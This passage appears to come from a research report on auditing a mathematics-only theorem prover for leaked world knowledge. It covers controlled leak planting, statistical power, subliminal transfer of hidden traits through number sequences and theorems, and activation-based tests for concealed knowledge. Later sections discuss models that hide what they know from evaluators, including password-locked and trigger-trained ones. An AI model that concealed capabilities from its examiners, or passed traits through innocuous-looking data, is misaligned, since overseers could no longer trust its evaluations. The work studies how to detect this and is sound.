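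Gulati and Wunder scored each record by dividing the model's loss on it by the original model's loss. They then calculated the AUC, which is the probability that a random record from one group scores higher than a random record from the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the score does not separate the groups, and values near 0 or 1 mean it separates them well. They kept the score only if the AUC for the retrained models was between 0.45 and 0.55.

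The score passed on a collection of scientific abstracts, with AUCs of 0.474 and 0.473 for the two models, but failed on a collection of books, with AUCs of 0.122 and 0.257. The comparison was probably at fault, because the deleted books and the comparison books came from different populations. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the second model's comparison books with unused ones from the same pool as the deleted books, its AUC rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They tried this only after seeing the failure and only on one model, so the result supports their explanation but doesn't prove it in general.

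A check on the original models had not revealed the problem because the AUC for the books was about 0.46 before the further training, inside the accepted range. An untrained network is therefore not a sufficient control for a prover test, since a bad set of decoys may cause problems only after training. The auditor also needs to run the test on clean provers, where it should detect nothing, and on leaky ones, where it should detect the leak.

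A model can also score in the accepted range because it is damaged. Gulati and Wunder tested methods that try to remove records without retraining. Four of seven settings of one method brought the average AUC into the accepted range, but the models' perplexity on the text they were supposed to retain was at least 12 times as high. An auditor should check that a prover can still prove ordinary theorems before interpreting its failure on a test of world knowledge.

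Gulati and Wunder used two further controls that would suit a prover. Repeating the original training with different randomness hardly changed the loss on the 200 records. A routine update that added 200 new records without deleting any changed the loss by 13 per cent as much as deletion did for the abstracts, and 6 per cent as much for the books. The provers being compared should therefore be at the same stage of training.

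### Planting leaks in a prover

In the design proposed here, the auditor would train provers with and without the leak, using the same architecture, number of training steps and computing budget for proof search. The auditor would replace items in the training data rather than add them, because extra data can change a prover regardless of what the data contain. In Gulati and Wunder's experiment, the retrained models had 150 training steps and the others 186, so some of the difference between them may come from the amount of training.

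Three kinds of leak would cover much of what might get into formal data:

- **English names.** The leaky run keeps English names for some symbols, while the clean run has meaningless strings of the same length. The dose is the share of files with English names. The test compares correct and swapped uses of names such as `add` and `mul`.
- **Physical constants.** The leaky run contains real constants inside otherwise ordinary theorems, and the clean run has random numbers in the same places. The dose is how often each constant appears. The test ranks constants among decoys.
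- **Human-selected theorems.** The leaky run gets some of its problems from a human library with the names removed. The clean run gets theorems that a program chose, matched for length and difficulty. The dose is the share of problems from the library. The test measures whether the prover finds other human-selected theorems more probable than matched alternatives.

Developers of language models already plant text a controlled number of times in training data to study memorisation. *Hubble* (2025) describes models trained on data in which planted texts appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The changes affect about 80 million tokens, which is 0.08 per cent of a corpus of 100 billion tokens and 0.016 per cent of a corpus of 500 billion. Comparing models trained on the two corpora shows how the effect of the same planted text changes when the corpus is five times larger. *Apertus* (2025) describes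 planting passages from old books between 1 and 128 times in the training data of a full-scale language model.

Placing several doses in one corpus would save an auditor many training runs. A leaky prover's corpus could contain some constants once, others 16 times and others 256 times, with the dose for each constant chosen at random. Constants left out at random would serve as a comparison within the same prover. This would work less well for English names, because a prover that learns the naming scheme from one file may apply it to every other file.

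The auditor also has to specify where the leak enters. Ye distinguishes between data in the values a model has to predict, in its inputs, in quantities calculated from other data, and in decisions about the model's design. Each stricter definition of deletion changed the measured effect. For one architecture, the average gap in loss for 2020 fell from 0.527 to 0.375 when deletion also covered the inputs. A physical constant could similarly enter a prover through a theorem, a step in a proof, a lemma derived from either, or the developers' choice of settings. A test that detects constants in theorem statements may miss those that appear only in proofs.

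### How many runs

The smallest dose that a test reliably detects gives its sensitivity to that kind of leak. The number of runs limits how strong a claim the auditor can make.

Suppose an auditor trains five clean and five leaky provers, and all five leaky ones score higher than every clean one. If the leak had no effect, every way of dividing the ten scores into two groups of five would be equally likely. The number of ways is

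10! / (5! × 5!) = 252

Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways. Only one of these puts the five highest scores in the leaky group, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004. This is strong evidence for a single comparison. But an auditor who tries three kinds of leak at five doses makes 15 comparisons, and the usual correction would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 1/300, which is below the smallest p-value that five runs per group can produce.

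Judging one suspect prover requires more clean runs. If the suspect has no leak, and the developers trained it exactly as they trained n clean provers, it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring highest. With five clean runs, the p-value cannot fall below 1/6, and reaching 1/20 requires 19 clean runs. The calculation also assumes that the developers did not choose the suspect from several attempts because it scored well on the test.

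An auditor who assumes that the scores follow a bell curve needs fewer runs. With five clean runs, a suspect that scores 2.34 sample standard deviations above their average would have a p-value of 0.05. But five scores are too few to check that assumption, which matters most at the extreme end of the curve.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) set a much higher standard for tests of whether a model trained on a particular example. They argue that researchers should report how many training examples a test detects at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent or less, because average accuracy doesn't show whether the test can identify any example with confidence. An auditor who relied on ranking alone would need 999 clean provers to reach that rate.

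A difference between the averages of two groups also doesn't establish the test's sensitivity. Even if a test detects all five leaky provers, its true detection rate could be as low as 55 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The auditor would need to detect 29 leaky provers out of 29 to show a rate of at least 90 per cent.

This is practical for a prover as small as Minimo. The auditor could train 19 clean runs, plus five leaky runs for each combination of kind and dose, for a total of 94. The auditor would then pick the most promising dose of each kind and train 29 fresh leaky runs with it, adding 87 more. At 8 to 16 hours per run, all 181 would take about 1,450 to 2,900 processor-hours.

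### When the clean runs share the leak

These comparisons assume that the clean runs are clean. The purpose of the audit is to find out whether the developers' cleaning worked, yet the clean runs use the same cleaned data as the prover under test. Suppose mathematics contributes m to every prover's score, an unnoticed leak contributes u, and a planted leak contributes k. Ignoring chance, the scores are:

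suspect prover = m + u

clean run = m + u

leaky run = m + u + k

The suspect matches the clean run whatever the value of u. The difference between the leaky and clean runs shows that the test can detect k, but it does not measure u. If the prover has already learned the planted facts from the unnoticed leak, k will be small, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the test is insensitive.

Mistakes of this sort occur in published sets of models. PolyPythia is a collection of small language models that researchers use to study chance variation between training runs. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that some of its models had all started from the same random weights, when they were supposed to start from different ones. They had to train replacements before making their comparison.

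Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* why a clean run is hard to replace. To know how often a test raises a false alarm, one has to know how the model would have behaved if it had not been trained on the data in question. Testing the same model on other data isn't enough, because the model might behave oddly on the target data for reasons unrelated to its training data.

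They also describe an exception, a ranking test in which someone draws a number at random from a list of N numbers and inserts it into the data. If the model never saw that number, the number's chance of ranking in the top k is at most k/N, so the test needs no clean runs.

Developers of a prover could use this to test their cleaning. Before running the cleaning program, they would insert random nine-digit numbers into comments, authors' names and other text that the program should delete. After training, they would check whether the prover ranked these numbers above others from the same draw. If it did, the cleaning had failed, and they would know the exact false-alarm rate. Otherwise, they would have evidence only about the places and doses they had tested.

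### Training on random theories

A more radical solution is to train comparison provers on theories that nobody chose. A program would invent a few symbols, generate axioms at random and derive theorems from them. A prover trained on these theorems could not learn which theorems people find interesting or pick up a constant from a human library.

A prover trained on random theories would also have learned different mathematics. It may have processed no numerals, while a prover trained on arithmetic has processed millions. If the arithmetic prover ranks physical constants higher, the cause could be a leak, or it could be that training on arithmetic made it favor certain numbers. Gulati and Wunder's comparison with the wrong books shows how easily such a mismatch can be mistaken for a real finding.

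Comparisons that change less at a time would help to separate the explanations.

| Comparison run | Human influence it removes | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, different seed | None | Only chance variation |
| Same axioms, theorems chosen by a program | Most of the choice of theorems | Topics and difficulty |
| Random theories | Most of the choice of axioms as well | Nearly all the mathematics |

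If a score falls when a program chooses the theorems and stays low with random theories, the human choice of theorems probably explains the original higher score. If it falls only with random theories, the axioms or the change of subject may explain the drop. The auditor can also compare how strongly each prover prefers true constants to matched decoys. General familiarity with numerals should affect constants and decoys equally, so most of its influence would cancel.

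Random theories also involve human influence, because someone has to decide which ones are worth keeping. Many random sets of axioms contradict themselves, so every statement is provable, and many others have only dull consequences. All the provers would share a proof checker, training code and probably hardware, so comparing them could not reveal a leak from any of these.

### Traits hidden in numbers

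Searching the data for forbidden content can also help check whether a reference is clean, but experiments on subliminal learning show that it can fail. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a preference to another through data that never mention it. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

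They first instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats. They then asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. They trained a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these sequences. Finally, they asked the student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

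Before this training, the student model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in as much as 50.4 per cent of answers with its standard instructions, and in 97.9 per cent with instructions that called it ChatGPT. But the effect was fragile. When the student trained with the ChatGPT instructions and answered with its standard ones, it mentioned wolves less than 1 per cent of the time.

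People and programs have had little success finding the trait in the data. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, report that Cloud and colleagues had other language models examine the teacher's output, but none of their methods identified the preference. Hadley and Gultepe argue that the numbers contain no hidden reference to the animal and that the pattern comes from meaningless quirks in the teacher's weights. Their evidence is that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another.

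Teachers can also pass on a bias through ordinary text. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, report that none of the defences tested in earlier work reliably detects or removes such a bias from the data. Their own method again needs something known to be clean, in this case text on similar subjects, which it compares with the suspect text. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), it scored 0.83 at identifying the topic of the bias when they knew which model was the teacher, but only 0.46 when they did not.

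### Why a shared starting point matters

At first it seemed that the teacher and student had to start from the same weights. A simplified version of the theoretical argument shows why this helps. Suppose both networks start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ as it acquires a trait. For a given input, let g be the gradient of the network's output, which describes how the output responds to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g · Δ. Training the student to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by

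step = η(g · Δ)g

where η is a small positive number. The amount of this step that points in the teacher's direction is

step · Δ = η(g · Δ)²

A square cannot be negative, so imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, moves the student closer to the teacher or leaves it equally close. This argument doesn't apply if the two networks start from different weights, because their outputs then differ for other reasons too.

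Tang and colleagues found that a shared starting point greatly strengthens the effect but is not necessary. They used small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, and trained many students on numbers from biased teachers and many control students on numbers from unbiased ones. The table shows how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control did, and the median increase among those students over their own controls.

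| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
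| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The weaker effects were small but far too common to be chance. When the starting weights and data order differed, 5,010 Pythia students exceeded every control; by chance, more than 586 would do so only 5 per cent of the time. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after the students had trained for so long that they had become worse at ordinary language.

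The studies disagree on several other points. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they adjusted all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small added component. Tang and colleagues adjusted all the weights and still found the effect, though they used a different model and training method. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students chose the teacher's animal almost every time. Because the results vary this much between experiments, an auditor who tested a prover once and found no effect would learn little.

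### Theorems from a leaky prover

A formal theorem can hide a trait at least as well as a list of numbers can, because the proof checker tests only whether the proof is valid. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier work found that transfer depends mainly on rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. In mathematics, these positions would be common wherever a model can choose freely, such as when it names a variable or orders two assumptions.

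Developers could remove many of these choices by having a program rename the variables and put the assumptions in a standard order, but this would not change which theorems were selected. Tang and colleagues kept only how often the teacher used each number in first position and drew new sequences at random from those frequencies. This preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. The frequency of certain theorems might therefore carry a trait even after a program rewrote them.

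The risk depends on where the theorems come from. AlphaGeometry's training theorems came from a random generator and a deduction engine, so no teacher model could pass anything on. AlphaProof trained on problems translated by Gemini, a much larger model with a different history, and the experiments suggest that transfer between such different models would usually be weak. All of these experiments also used student models that had already learned from human text what a wolf is. A prover trained from scratch may have nothing corresponding to the trait. Tang and colleagues found that language models very early in training acquired almost no preference even from strongly biased teachers.

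Self-play is more favourable to subliminal learning, because the same network writes the theorems and learns from them. Suppose developers discover that an axiom file contained physical constants. They delete the constants and restart training from the original random weights, but keep the theorems the leaky prover wrote because producing them took a lot of compute. The new prover would then learn from a teacher with the same starting weights. It is safer to discard those theorems and start again with a new seed.

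An auditor could measure this danger directly by training one prover with planted constants and another without them. Both would then write theorems, and a program would remove every theorem that contained one of the constants. New provers would each train on one teacher's remaining theorems, some starting from that teacher's initial weights and others from different weights. If the students of the teacher trained with the constants ranked those constants higher than the other students did, information about the constants would have passed through theorems that didn't contain them.

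This is far from certain to happen, because most of the experiments transferred a general preference, which may be much easier to convey than nine exact digits. The preference can also spread to related ideas. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colours and found that students often moved towards colours related to the teacher's favourite. The auditor should therefore also test for related facts, such as other constants from the same field.

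### From small provers to large ones

Ye's models each took 3 to 18 minutes to retrain on one processor, and the whole study took about 600 processor-hours. For large models, the computation required is the main obstacle. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) notes that reliable comparisons of models trained with and without a particular record typically need dozens of matched models, which is prohibitive for large modern systems. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) treats about 16 comparison models as a small number and finds that tests improve with more.

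Developers will therefore want to measure sensitivity on small provers and apply the results to a large one, but existing evidence gives little reason to expect the results to carry over. In Ye's study, models with different architectures memorised different amounts of the same training data. Tang and colleagues found that their smallest Pythia model passed preferences to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. A larger prover may also infer more from the same leak, so a dose that is harmless and undetectable in a small prover could matter in a large one.

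A dose series at three or four prover sizes would show whether sensitivity changes steadily with size. If the smallest detectable dose falls from 64 repetitions to 16 and then to 4 as provers grow, developers have some basis for predicting it at the next size. If the results show no steady trend, developers have no such basis and would need to train at least a few large provers with the leak.

Planting real facts in a very capable prover would create the system that the safety proposal is meant to avoid. At full scale, developers should instead plant random numbers, which contain no information about people or physics. Developers could put these numbers in the prover they intend to use, as the developers of Apertus did with passages from old books, and measure how well it remembers rare items without paying for a second training run.

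## Telling concealed knowledge from absent knowledge

Suppose a prover ranks the proton's mass ratio 512th among 1,024 candidates, about what random guessing would give on average. The ranking alone can't show whether the prover never learned the number, learned it and is hiding it, or learned it in a form that the question doesn't elicit.

Psychologists developed the Concealed Information Test for a similar problem, in which a suspect denies knowing anything about a crime. According to *Effects of Mood on Psychophysiological Detection of Concealed Information*, the test detects information that a person "cannot or does not want to disclose", so it doesn't depend on why the person doesn't disclose it.

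### How the test works on people

*It's a match!?* gives the example of a bank robber who escapes by car. The examiner asks how the robber fled, offers a train, a bike, a taxi, a car and a bus, and measures the suspect's reaction to each. The robber recognises the car and reacts to it more strongly than to the other options. An innocent suspect who has heard nothing about the case has no reason to react differently to the car. General nervousness does little to distort the comparison, because it affects the reactions to all five options.

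The examiner can also control the risk of a false accusation. With five options, an innocent person has a one-in-five chance of reacting most strongly to the true one. The chance of doing so on at least four of six questions is about 1.7 per cent.

A strong reaction shows that a suspect knows a detail, but it doesn't show how the suspect learned it. Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, warns that innocent people may learn details of a crime from the press or police questioning. Similarly, a prover could recognise a physical constant because the same digits occur in permitted mathematics.

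In an early experiment by David Lykken, the test detected 88 per cent of people who had committed a staged crime and accused nobody falsely. *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test* cites a meta-analysis with an average detection rate of 83 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent. The two field studies in Ben-Shakhar's review, both on Israeli police cases, had false-alarm rates of 2 and 5 per cent but missed 42 and 20 per cent of the guilty. The police asked each suspect only two or so questions, which may explain some of the misses.

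Some people show no reaction because they have forgotten the detail. One or two weeks after a staged crime, participants no longer reacted to some minor details, though they still reacted to central ones such as the weapon. The choice of measurement matters too. In *The effect of age-related decline in physiological activity*, skin conductance differed significantly between questions whose answers people were hiding and questions they could not answer, but breathing did not.

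Recognising a detail and trying to hide that recognition may produce different reactions. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Signals Associated with Orienting Response and Arousal Inhibition*, recorded the brain waves of 40 people. Half stole a pair of earrings in a staged crime and then tried to suppress their reactions. The others watched a video of the theft and tried to react naturally. In both groups, a brain wave about 0.6 seconds after an item appeared was larger for the earrings than for the other items. A later wave, at about 1.85 seconds, differed between the earrings and the other items only in the group suppressing its reactions. The link to hiding is tentative, because the later wave came from an exploratory analysis and the two groups had learned about the earrings in different ways.

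### Reading recognition inside a language model

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) applies the same idea to a model's activations. The items are multiple-choice questions from public tests, including the biology questions used in the filtering experiments. The model reads each question with its options, and Dingeto records the activations at the last token of every option in place of the suspect's bodily reactions.

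The method first has to learn what recognition looks like in the model. Dingeto takes questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each one, the method subtracts the average activations for the wrong options from the activations for the right one. Averaging these differences over all the questions gives a direction w:

w = average of (x_right − average x_wrong)

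Dingeto scores each option in a new question as x · w and treats the highest-scoring option as the one the model recognises. Suppose four options score 0.2, 1.9, 0.1 and 0.4, and the model chooses the first. The model apparently recognises the second, and the gap of 1.7 between those two scores is a warning sign of concealment. If the model doesn't know the answer, no option should stand out and the gap should be small.

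Some other detectors need examples from models that developers assume to be honest. *Seamless Deception* (2026), for example, describes a classifier trained on stories from models that conceal something and from their unmodified versions. Dingeto's method can identify the answer a model recognises without such examples, because it uses the wrong options for comparison. Calculating w still requires knowing which of the model's answers are right. A version that found the direction without labels was nearly as accurate on one test (81.2 per cent against 82.5), although Dingeto still used labels to choose among the possible directions. The warning sign, however, requires an unmodified copy of the same model for comparison.

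The table shows how often the method found the right answer. The baseline is its success rate on questions the model could not answer. Guessing would score 25 per cent. A password-locked model answers well only when the prompt contains a password.

| Models | Right answer recognised | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models with instructions to deceive | 70–87% | 28–40% |
| Model trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 85% | 30% |
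| Password-locked model | 93% | about 30% |
| Model with circuit breaking | 90% | about 30% |
| Gemma model after unlearning | 39% | 35% |
| Qwen model after unlearning, two methods | 36% and 38% | 35% |

The method therefore found most hidden answers, while unlearning generally reduced recognition to about the level seen on questions the model had never been able to answer. One other model kept part of the signal after unlearning. The result for circuit breaking is especially useful because O'Brien and colleagues' circuit-broken model had appeared to contain less knowledge than their filtered models.

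A test with only two options can mislead, because a probe may detect which answer the model is about to give and choose the other. Such a probe scored 98.5 per cent in Dingeto's experiments, but fell to chance when fitted on honest answers and tested on concealed ones. Probing a prover with two swapped names, such as `add` and `mul`, could cause the same problem.

Dingeto reports AUCs, which measure how well the warning score distinguishes questions the model can't answer from questions whose answers it conceals, but does not give detection and false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the detection rate at a 4 per cent false-alarm rate, the rate in the human test, can be calculated from each AUC.

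| Model | AUC | Implied detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 0.718 | 17% |
| Circuit breaking | 0.848 | 38% |
| Password-locked | 0.892 | 50% |

These rates are for single questions, but an examiner normally judges a person on several. Averaging the warning scores from 25 independent questions would raise even the lowest rate to about 99 per cent, though questions put to one model are rarely independent.

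Dingeto limits the claim to models not trained to evade the method. The method also can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had. This matters less for a prover, since the auditor mainly wants to know whether the model has the knowledge now.

### Would a prover hide what it knows?

Ambach, Assmann and colleagues (2019) write in *Evaluative Observation in a Concealed Information Test* that "concealing information is always a social behavior." *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) suggests that an AI system might be better able to strategically deceive people about its abilities if it knows that it is an AI, that someone may be evaluating it, and that its answers can affect its later training. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that such awareness decisively affects how well evaluations work.

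None of these facts follows from the axioms. A prover that deliberately hid the proton's mass ratio would have to know both the number and something about an examiner. Knowing about an examiner would be enough to fail the audit, and would probably be more dangerous than knowing the number. Deliberate concealment is therefore an unlikely explanation for a null result unless the prover has already learned a good deal about the world. But an auditor can't rule it out completely, because a prover that had learned that much might hide that knowledge too.

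A model can also withhold answers without representing an examiner at all. Dingeto's model that answered wrongly without a trigger had been trained to do so. Developers could cause something similar if they found physical constants in a prover's proofs and penalised it for writing them, instead of deleting them from the data and retraining from scratch. The prover would stop writing the constants but might still retain them.

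### Knowledge that no task calls for

A more likely explanation is that the prover has stored a fact but has never had a task that uses it. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with rats in classic maze experiments. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed. When they later became hungry or thirsty, they went quickly to the right places. The paper argues that AI systems usually fail to use information in this way.

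In one study, models were trained from scratch on strings of arbitrary symbols. Each "codebook" paired 40 input symbols with symbols from a set of 128. Some training documents listed a codebook's pairs, and others used the codebook to encode a message. For certain codebooks, some pairs appeared in the lists but never in an encoded message. The models could recite these pairs and could use them to encode messages when the list was in the prompt, but scored close to zero without it.

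Like a mathematics-only prover, these models learned no natural language. An auditor who tested them only on encoding would have wrongly concluded that their training data never included the missing pairs. But Lampinen and colleagues trained the models to predict all of that data, whereas a prover trained only to choose proof steps might store less of the other information in its data.

The way a fact appears in training also affects whether a model can use it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's birthday, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work in the same order. The models memorised the text almost perfectly. After further training on questions about half of the people, they answered only 9.7 per cent of questions about the other half correctly. When the training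 data had five biographies per person, in varied wording and order, they answered 96.6 per cent correctly.

Probes helped to explain the difference. When each person had only one biography, a probe at the person's name predicted the employer only about 2 per cent of the time, while a probe just before the employer's name was close to 100 per cent accurate. The models had tied the employer to the preceding details rather than to the person. A prover might similarly recall a physical constant only after the other constants that came before it in a file.

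Ordinary language models also know more than they express. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three of them on about 1,700 factual questions. They measured how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one, using either the model's output probabilities or a linear classifier on its activations. The classifier showed 40 per cent more knowledge than the output probabilities on average, with a range of 14 to 57 per cent. For 9 per cent of questions, it ranked the right answer first even though the model never gave that answer in 1,000 attempts. The classifier was trained on about 2,000 similar questions, so it may have learned for itself some of what right answers look like.

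### Different predictions

Deliberate concealment and unexpressed knowledge should produce different results in several tests. The table lists the predictions for a prover, and no one appears to have tested any of them.

| Test | Deliberate concealment | Unexpressed knowledge | No knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the text that came before the fact in training | Fact may still not appear | Fact should appear | Chance |
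| Ask many questions with several options | True option may come up less often than chance | Chance or above | Chance |
| Change the signs of an examination | Results may change | No change | No change |
| Read recognition from the activations | True option stands out | True option stands out if the question reaches the fact | No option stands out |

Scores below chance would suggest concealed knowledge. Ben-Shakhar describes a related test in which people who deny knowing the answers have to guess them, and people who do know the answers find it hard to guess at random. On 100 questions with four options each, a prover that picks at random should get about 25 right. It would get 10 or fewer right in less than one in 1,000 such tests. Ignorance would be a poor explanation for that score, though the auditor would first have to check in clean runs that the true options were not just less attractive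 as mathematics.

An auditor can't easily vary the signs that the prover is being tested, because the prover can't read a notice saying so. The auditor could instead compare the prover's performance on problems that resemble its training problems with its performance on unfamiliar ones, or change the time limit. Further training, as in the experiments with filtered biology data, would be less useful because it could either bring out concealed knowledge or teach the prover something it didn't know.

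### Asking the question in symbols

A prover without natural language can understand almost no questions about the world, so its failure to react to one doesn't show that it lacks the relevant knowledge. In the same way, a suspect who can't read the word "car" won't react to it more than to "train", even if they clearly remember escaping by car.

Projects that write physics in Lean show that the symbols contain little of a physical fact. *Lean4Physics* (2025) describes a library based on seven units, including units of time, length and mass, because physics rests on rules derived from experiments rather than on pure definitions. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) distinguishes checking mathematical reasoning from validating its physical meaning, and recommends documenting the physical interpretation alongside the formal definition. Cleaning removes that documentation, leaving a number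 and its relations to other formal objects but nothing to explain that the number is a mass. The auditor can therefore test only whether the prover treats that number differently from equally good alternatives.

To adapt Dingeto's method, the auditor could state that a whole number exists in a certain range, offer five candidates as examples, and read the activations at the last digit of each. The direction w would have to come from items the prover already knows. These could be arbitrary numbers that occur often in the permitted training data, with unused numbers as the alternatives. They would be better than simple arithmetic, such as 7 × 8 = 56 among several wrong products, because a direction found from arithmetic might mark statements that follow from the axioms, and the values of physical constants do not follow from them.

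The auditor should also test for knowledge that the prover shows only in a particular context. The auditor could take a file from a public library of formal physics, clean it the same way as the training data, cut it off just before a constant, and have the prover continue it. If a copy of the file had leaked into the training data, the prover would then see the same cues it had learned to use in training.

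### When a null result means absence

Suppose the training data accidentally includes a file of constants that gives the proton-to-electron mass ratio as the fraction 183615267/100000, always after the same three constants. The auditor asks about the whole number 183,615,267 on its own, and the prover ranks it no higher than the decoys. The prover may still be able to complete the file perfectly, in which case the question failed to elicit what it had learned.

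Planted numbers can reveal this problem. Before training, the developers write random numbers as fractions in similar lists. The auditor later asks about these numbers in exactly the same way as the constants. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) uses planted items to study models that predict people's movements, so the approach is not limited to language.

In a hypothetical test, an auditor asks a prover to pick each of 100 planted numbers and 100 constants from five candidates. A prover that guesses should get about 20 right in each set of 100, with a standard deviation of 4.

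| Planted numbers recognised | Constants recognised | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 19 | The question does not reach facts learned in this form |
| 81 | 21 | Most of the constants are absent in this form |
| 81 | 64 | Many of the constants have leaked |

Only the middle row's result is evidence that the knowledge is absent, and even then some constants could have leaked. If the prover picks the right number 81 per cent of the time when it has learned it and 20 per cent otherwise, a prover that had learned about 13 of the constants would still score 21 or lower once in 20 tests. After a result like the top row's, the auditor should revise the question until it brings out the planted numbers, and only then try it on the constants. Otherwise, the auditor might try many questions on the constants until one succeeded by luck.

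The planted numbers must not be easier to extract than constants that really leaked. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, facts about a person were far easier to extract when the training data included several versions of that person's biography. If the developers plant each number in five forms, the test may detect all of them and still miss a constant that leaked in only one. They should plant each number in a single form and use different numbers to test different forms. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that including several versions of some people's biographies helped the models answer questions about other people. Planting numbers in several forms could therefore also make real constants easier to detect, but it would change the prover being tested.

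Planted numbers are a poor check for deliberate concealment. A prover that knew about its examiners might hide real constants but reveal the planted numbers, since it would have no reason to hide random ones, and this would produce the result in the middle row. Reading the prover's activations could distinguish concealment from ignorance, because if the prover is hiding the true constants, they should stand out from the alternatives in its activations even though its output doesn't distinguish them.
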